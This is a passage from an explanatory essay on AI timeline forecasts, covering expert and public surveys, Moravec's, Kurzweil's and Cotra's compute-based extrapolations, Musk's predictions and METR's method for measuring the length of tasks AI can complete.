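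AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the date of 2042 doesn't reflect anything researchers learned in between.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The 2016 survey asked researchers about 32 achievements. Their median date for AI writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade was 2026, and language models could do this by about 2023. Their median date for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was about 2050. AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. That is a different contest, but the Putnam forecast still seems to have been more than 20 years too late.

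Other forecasts were too early. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. A handful of cases is weak evidence, because people can pick mathematics to argue that AI is ahead of schedule or laundry to argue that it is behind. Still, the milestones that people usually cite as having arrived much earlier than forecast involve text, code and mathematics, while folding laundry requires a robot to handle soft objects.

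The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes these forecasts. The website has probably arrived early. Programmers were already getting entire apps from 10 or 20 hours of unsupervised AI work by December 2025, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. (Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reviews the year's evidence on when AGI might come.)

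VentureBeat reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 22 years, or by 2045. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The survey's milestone is harder to meet, since the AI must produce such theorems routinely and choose them itself. But a first result of this kind after three years makes 2045 look very late.

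### Every task or every occupation

The last column of the table comes from a second way of asking about the same thing. The survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, but it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the most recent one. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and wording explain part of it. Perhaps "all occupations" makes people picture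 specific jobs, such as surgeon or judge, and imagine everything that could go wrong, which the more abstract "every task" does not.

The experts' forecast of 2047 applies to only one of the 2023 survey's questions, the one about HLMI. If machines that can do any human job arrive in 2060, it would be accurate to say either that they came 13 years later than the survey's HLMI date or that they came 56 years earlier than its date for automating all occupations.

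Headlines cite the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported 2059 and acknowledged that the aggregate "biasedly" left out the question on full automation, which had produced much later dates in 2016. The trend across the surveys is more reliable than any single date, because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, by 17 years for HLMI and by 66 years for the automation of all occupations.

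### The same questions for experts, superforecasters and the public

FRI, which ran the 2022 persuasion tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. For LEAP, FRI regularly asks the same questions of AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged, though FRI weights the group's answers to match the US population.

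Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

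The forecasts imply a particular speed. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings, and there were 8.4 months left in the year, so

T = 8.4 · ln 2 / ln(3.4/1.5) ≈ 7 months

According to Wiblin, the 50% horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. The median expert had in effect forecast a return to the earlier seven-month pace. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from April, it would reach about 6.4 hours by December.

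The panel's longer-range forecasts fall much further below the trend. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen by autumn 2026 if each doubling took four months and by early 2027 if each took seven. The question is somewhat harder than an eight-hour horizon because it also covers longer tasks, but this can hardly account for a difference of three years, let alone ten. The experts' two answers also fit together badly, since they expected the horizon to more than double within the year and then take at least three more years to double roughly once more.

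Schrittwieser was right about these experts, at least for software tasks, because they expected progress to fall well short of the existing trend.

An earlier wave of LEAP, on how AI might speed up AI research, included a forecast of the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

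In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than the experts did to the AI results that then occurred. But in 2026 they expect AI to be able to complete long software tasks two years sooner than the experts do.

### What the 2050 date for AGI means

The LEAP panel forecast that more than half of its own members would agree in 2050 that AGI exists. People often quote this as experts expecting AGI in 2050. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

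The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Because of that condition, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This calculation is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions and assumes that the probability rises evenly between those years, but it shows that even the cautious headline date of 2050 is earlier than the point at which these experts think AGI becomes as likely as not.

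For an earlier question on AI progress by 2030, LEAP's participants estimated what share of the panel would say that reality best matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. FRI's report first presented such numbers as probabilities that the scenario would happen. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. FRI corrected the wording after a reader objected.

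Other groups of experts give far earlier dates. In a survey before a February 2026 summit, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. In an October 2026 poll of only 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI more loosely, as roughly the level of a well-educated person across many intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% still thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Unless nearly all the other respondents gave early dates, at least a few people believed both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most two years away.

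### What the public expects

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose least for the public, by 0.07 points, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters.

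National polls more often measure whether people welcome AI than how fast they think it will advance. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 17% of American adults and 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Someone who doesn't expect a positive effect could expect very little from AI or a great deal.

Anthropic asked more directly about capability in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. The staff know more about AI than most people, but they work for a company that sells it, and their jobs involve a lot of programming.

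In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, another Anthropic study, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that the median US adult's answers fit a scenario in which AI raises GDP by 8% and cuts employment in cognitive work by 4% by 2030.

The public has sometimes expected advanced AI sooner than experts have. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* found that experts in AI and robotics typically gave dates for high-level machine intelligence decades later than non-experts did. In a 2023 national survey by the Sentience Institute, the median American expected sentient AI within five years, a forecast few researchers would have endorsed. Many people seem to expect some dramatic form of AI soon without expecting much change in their own jobs. None of these polls included a question about whether AI had advanced faster than respondents once expected, so they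 provide little evidence on that point.

### Exponential-growth bias

One explanation for low forecasts is exponential-growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly a quantity becomes large when it grows by a constant factor. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people an index of pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate it five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In tasks of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Telling them about exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

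The LEAP forecast of 2037 for eight-hour tasks could reflect the same mistake, but nobody seems to have demonstrated the bias for AI with an experiment like Wagenaar and Sagaria's. Their participants had only a column of numbers, which gave them little reason to expect the growth to stop. A LEAP panellist may know what four-month doublings add up to and still think that a shortage of chips or training data will interrupt them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to tell people to assume that the trend continues and then check their arithmetic.

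The AI Digest survey gives some reason to doubt that poor arithmetic is the main problem. Its revenue forecasts were too low partly because growth sped up, and understanding compound growth would not have prevented that mistake.

### Dates that moved later

Many forecasts for when AGI will arrive moved later in 2025. They should have kept moving earlier if AI had consistently progressed faster than forecasters expected. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system went from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 a year later. That system must, among other things, pass a long conversational test against human judges and assemble a model car, so it needs physical skill that LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out. The AI 2027 forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025.

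Wiblin recalls that people in the field were pessimistic by October 2025. AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, seemed too unreliable to use, and the public considered OpenAI's GPT-5 a flop. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. He attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers started using in December.

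The measured trend had not turned in the same way. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on the existing trend in capabilities when people decided it was a failure. He thinks people later became enthusiastic because the chance of an error at each step had fallen low enough for them to hand over whole projects. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 50-step project without an error in 36% of attempts. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds in 78%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a tool that usually fails into one that usually works, and people who judge AI by its usefulness to them will see a leap even when benchmarks show steady progress.

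By July 2026 Wiblin had moved his expected date for AGI about a year earlier, and he thought this shift was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January he had said he would be shocked if companies fully automated AI R&D in 2027, and that it became plausible around 2029 or 2030. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. He was surprised by AI companies' revenue and by how early useful agents arrived, but not by the growth in METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every four months, as he had expected.

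He still considers the mid-2030s a real possibility. AI remains much worse at messy work, such as running a small shop, than at well-specified programming, and no existing test can show whether that gap is shrinking.

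## Earlier extrapolations: Moore's law, Moravec, Kurzweil and Musk

Most of the dates that researchers gave for human-level AI are still years away. Technology curves have a longer record, because engineers were extending them decades before anyone plotted AI performance. The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, many engineers wrote that heat and stray atoms would soon stop progress, and similar warnings appeared in 1996. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Moravec (1998), recounts that chips improved faster after the first round of warnings.

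One famous trend that lasted is weak evidence about trends in general, since people tend to forget the ones that broke. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they repeatedly picked a past year, fitted a trend to only the six years of data before it, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

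### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that the cost returns to the line after a bad year, but a random walk does not. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, the random-walk forecast for every later year starts from the higher price. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m yearly changes.

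The expected squared error of this forecast is

E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Inside the second bracket, τ comes from future shocks, which pile up year after year. The term τ²/m comes from measuring the drift wrongly. A slope that is slightly off does little harm next year and a lot of harm in 20 years, while a longer record makes the slope more accurate. The fraction in front allows for the fact that K is itself an estimate.

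With a record of ten yearly changes (m = 10), the second bracket is 2 + 4/10 = 2.4 for a forecast two years ahead and 6 + 36/10 = 9.6, four times as much, for one six years ahead. The formula gives the squared error, so the error band is twice as wide at six years as at two. For solar panels, K is about 0.15, which makes the typical error a factor of 1.3 after two years and 1.7 after six.

More data help only up to a point. For a forecast six years ahead, the formula gives 26.4 with five yearly changes in the record and 12.3 with ten. It would still give 6 with an unlimited record, because nobody can predict future shocks. When the forecast horizon equals the length of the record (τ = m), uncertainty about the slope adds as much to the squared error as the future shocks do, and at longer horizons it adds more.

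The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added this tendency to the model, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but over longer periods costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. Experts have sometimes done much worse. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

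The result supports extrapolation, but Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies after seeing each one's full record. They left out nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and 12 others that had not clearly improved, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude these.

Technologies that improve quickly are also harder to forecast. The cost of sequencing DNA fell much faster than that of solar panels, but its yearly shocks were more than five times as large (K = 0.83). When a forecast of sequencing costs is based on ten yearly changes, the formula gives a typical error after six years of a factor of about 18.

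Wright's law, proposed in 1936, links cost to the total number of units produced so far rather than to the date, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than a simple time trend. In most cases both methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

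These studies forecast the cost of a product that people could already make. To predict in the same way when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster must also know how much computing power it requires and assume that having this much power will be enough to produce the intelligence.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec began with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina reports edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection:

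1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing speed by 100,000 and got 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the whole brain. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once that much computing cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

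In 1998, AI programs typically ran on machines that performed about 500 million instructions per second, 17.6 doublings short of the target. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, starting from 1998, the machines would reach the target in about 2033, 2024 and 2016, respectively.

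Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Grace (2015), checking prices 17 years later, found them "pretty consistent" with his curve. Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, an interview with Ray Kurzweil, gives a figure of 130 billion calculations per second per dollar for 2023. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, slightly more than Moravec's target. The comparison is rough, because a calculation on a modern AI chip isn't the same as an instruction on a general-purpose computer.

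In the mid-1980s, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec estimated that the brain performed 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 100 trillion and lowered the price to $1,000. The date hardly moved, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

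The step from computing power to intelligence is the weaker one. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". His main evidence was the history of AI. From 1960 to 1990, a typical AI program had only about a million instructions per second, and the field made little progress. When researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and drive cars long distances. This suggests that a lack of computing power can hold AI back, but it doesn't show that enough computing power will make a machine intelligent.

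Moravec used chess to check his estimate. By his measure, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the brain's computing power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that share, and a third would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the computing power.

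A thousand dollars' worth of chips can now perform as many calculations per second as Moravec estimated a brain does, but no machine at that price can do everything a person can. The hardware also needs the right program, which developers now find by training models on far larger computers. Moravec partly foresaw this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large collections of examples and pass the results to the robots. His date for cheap hardware did not account for the time and money needed for that training.

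In the same article he compared AI to rising water that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover physical movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last, within another half century, or by about 2048. So Moravec expected machines to match people at everything some two decades after the hardware became cheap. His order has held up fairly well, at least in that mathematics has come before robots folding laundry.

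### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil (2001) drew a steeper curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which plotted how much computing speed $1,000 had bought in 49 machines of the twentieth century. The points bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He thought Moore's law would end by 2019 but that another technology would take over, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

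*Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004) quotes Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. The magazine Computerwoche lists a more specific forecast, that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020.

Computing kept getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, as Kurzweil expected, but the acceleration he predicted did not arrive. He had forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. By the figure in his own interview, it bought about 1.3 × 10^14 in 2023, about 77 times less. According to Moravec, $1,000 bought a million instructions per second in 1990, so the 2023 figure represents 27 doublings in 33 years, or one every 15 months. In 2001, Kurzweil had already counted a doubling every year and expected the pace to increase. At one doubling every 15 months, $1,000 would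 buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2031.

His best-known date is 2029, but sources differ on what he predicted for it. AI Impacts, summarising his 2005 book on the singularity, says he expected a machine to pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges talking to it by text could not tell it from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a much larger claim, that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". A program could pass the Turing test and still be unable to do physical work such as repairing a sink, so anyone who scores the forecast in 2029 will have to choose between the two claims.

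Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, when he expects technology to change too fast for unaided humans to understand, rests on similar arithmetic. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, and by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy that much computing power. Even if it does, the calculation only predicts when the hardware will be available, and a separate argument is needed to show that it will think better than humanity.

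Kurzweil also applied his law to progress itself. He wrote that its rate was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Nobody can check this, because there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to deal with the step that Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly assumed. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, which she defined as AI that could make the world economy grow 20% to 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now.

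Including training changes the comparison a great deal. If a brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, as Moravec thought, it performs about 10^23 in its first 30 years. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, also took about 10^23 calculations, but GPT-3 was far less capable than a 30-year-old. Either the brain performs more calculations than Moravec thought or machines learn much less efficiently than people do.

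Cotra therefore used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, and the highest was all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution. The anchors in between were estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. According to *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the method, these neural network anchors determine most of the result. Epoch AI explains that she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

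She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. That depended on how much companies would spend, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The combined forecast gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved that date to about 2040, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had advanced faster than she expected, but she had also lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, and thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough to produce it. Only the first reason is about the pace of progress, so the ten-year shift overstates how far AI had exceeded her expectations.

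In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the writer Scott Alexander judges the premises of Cotra's model impressively correct, including its forecast that computing for AI would keep growing, but its conclusion "twenty years too late". He attributes much of the error to algorithms, which improved faster than she had assumed.

A wrong estimate of how fast algorithms improve can shift a forecast by years. Suppose transformative AI needs a billion times as much effective computing as developers have today, which is about 30 doublings, and that spending and cheaper hardware supply one doubling a year. If better algorithms add another doubling every three years, the wait is 22.5 years. If they add one every year, it is 15. Two forecasters using these different rates would disagree by more than seven years even if both were exactly right about hardware.

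Alexander's verdict assumes human-level AI will arrive around 2030, which is itself a forecast, and the median expert on FRI's panel expects AGI much later. Cotra's original target was also more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because it required an economic boom, which could come years after the technology. The date she forecast in 2020 looks too late to many people who follow AI closely, but events have not yet shown it to be wrong.

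Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach. *Bio Anchors* quotes a paraphrase of his argument, which says that people keep using biology to estimate that AGI is 30 years away, and will still be doing so two years before it arrives. Moravec's record doesn't fit this well, because from the mid-1980s on his date for the hardware stayed between about 2020 and 2030, and so got closer over time. Yudkowsky's broader doubt is harder to answer, because each of these forecasts depends on knowing how much computing intelligence needs, and none of the forecasters had a machine of human-level intelligence to measure.

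### Musk's dates

Musk has predicted faster progress than has occurred, while contest forecasters and surveyed experts mostly predicted slower progress. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by 2025. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said this might happen "by the end of this year" and "no later than next year". He also expected AI to be smarter than humanity collectively, probably by 2030 or 2031.

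| Date of prediction | AI will be smarter than | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Any single human | 2025 | Missed, on any broad meaning of "smarter" |
| January 2026 | Any single human ("might") | End of 2026 | Not yet due in October 2026 |
| January 2026 | Any single human ("no later than") | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | All of humanity together ("probably") | 2030 or 2031 | Not yet due |

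In March 2024, Musk's deadline was at most 21 months away. Almost two years later, in January 2026, the latest date he allowed for the same event was 23 months away.

Whether he was wrong about 2025 depends on what "smarter than any human" means, and he named no test. If it means better than everyone at one mental task, computers achieved that long ago in arithmetic and later in chess. The natural reading is that a single system matches or beats the best person at every kind of mental work. FRI's definition of AGI is less demanding, because AI would not have to match the very best people, but AI did not meet even that definition in 2025. At the end of the year, the best system still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld.

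The end of 2026 is a weaker test of Musk's judgement, because he said only "might". If AI has not passed FRI's bar by the end of 2027, his firmer prediction will have failed too.

The prediction about all of humanity is harder to test. One could compare computing power, but the result depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses. At 2023 prices, matching eight billion brains would cost about $6 trillion by Moravec's estimate and about $770 trillion by Kurzweil's. A more useful test would be whether AI systems, working without people, make more scientific discoveries in a year than all human researchers do. People would still disagree about how to count discoveries, but such a result would be hard to mistake for ordinary progress.

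Some of his other predictions at Davos are easier to check. He expected Tesla's robotaxis to be "very, very widespread" in the United States by the end of 2026, and Tesla to be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. He also expected space to be the cheapest place to run AI within three years at the latest. He ended by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". That preference for optimism is a reason not to treat his dates as his median estimates.

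People predicted dates that were too early long before Musk did. In 1974 Moravec estimated that the brain performs a trillion operations per second, and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Researchers would then use it to develop the programs. Nobody funded such a project, so the prediction was never fairly tested. But by his later estimate, a machine that met the target in 1984 would have had only a hundredth of the power it needed.

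## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Moravec and Kurzweil plotted computing power, so they had to guess how much of it intelligence needs. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, avoids that guess by plotting what AI systems can do. It gives them tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. METR published its chart in March 2025, and according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors now study it obsessively, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score on it.

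The chart shows each system's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI system works. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

### Timing people and testing AI

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which started with 170 tasks from three families.

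| Family | Tasks | Time a person needs | Example or type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine learning problems |

No single benchmark would have covered the range of ability METR had to measure. Second Thoughts explains that METR needed questions easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs in one go.

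To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no human timings.

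Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. RE-Bench gives a continuous score, so an attempt at one of its tasks succeeded if it matched the average score people had reached after about eight hours.

### From success rates to a trend

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

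p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h and β are numbers METR chooses to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so no single type of problem dominates the fit.

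The formula is easier to read as odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has 4 to 1 odds of completing a 15-minute task, or an 80% chance. Its odds of completing a four-hour task are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting p to 80% makes the odds 4, so

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

With a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a β of 0.6 it is a tenth. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenfold difference. Someone who needs an AI to succeed four times out of five can therefore rely on it only for tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

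A model's chance of completing a particular task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot log h against each model's release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days over the six years between those releases, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

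METR is more confident in this slope than in any single horizon. If its one-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratios between models change little.

### Disputes about the human timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed too few people, that they were a biased sample of its researchers' own peers, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. *The latest AI scaling graph*, which appeared in Marcus's newsletter, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of difficulty. One of its examples is a payment-processing program, which METR lists at an average of 23 hours 37 minutes of expert work.

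In January, METR (2026) published a lead author's answers to such criticism. He conceded that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster than the people METR had hired. AI's time horizons would be shorter if measured against those engineers.

Two other choices make the horizons shorter than they might have been. Almost half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and METR ignored those attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Treating a failure after five hours as evidence that a task takes more than five hours would have raised the estimated task times, and so the horizons. METR also averaged people's times using the geometric mean. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The author estimated that ordinary averages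 would have made the task times about 25% longer.

His main defence is that such choices hardly affect the trend if METR makes them consistently. Halving every task time would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. Since the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, he thinks the slope over the whole period would change little even if the error grew with task length.

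This works better for the six-year trend than for the recent one. Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, pointed out that most of the long tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in the estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. Kwa and colleagues had found something similar when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The horizon on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. The people who estimated its task times imagined an engineer who already knew the code, and they underestimated the easiest tasks most. That made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend line too steep, which probably explains the faster doubling.

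Knowledge of the project matters more than the averaging rules. When METR compared its own programmers with contractors on a small set of real fixes to its code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI performance matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times but was worse than the programmers' times would suggest. If the same ratios held for longer tasks, 12 hours of a contractor's work might take someone who knew the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer.

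As for realism, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as quickly on both. This partly answers Witkin's objection, although even METR's messier tasks had solutions that a program could check.

Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer by sight, with less reliable data. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. According to the January answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's chart therefore shows progress on well-specified software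 and research tasks, and its absolute numbers don't apply to intelligence in general.

### The horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks and removing 15 for a total of 228 (METR, 2026).

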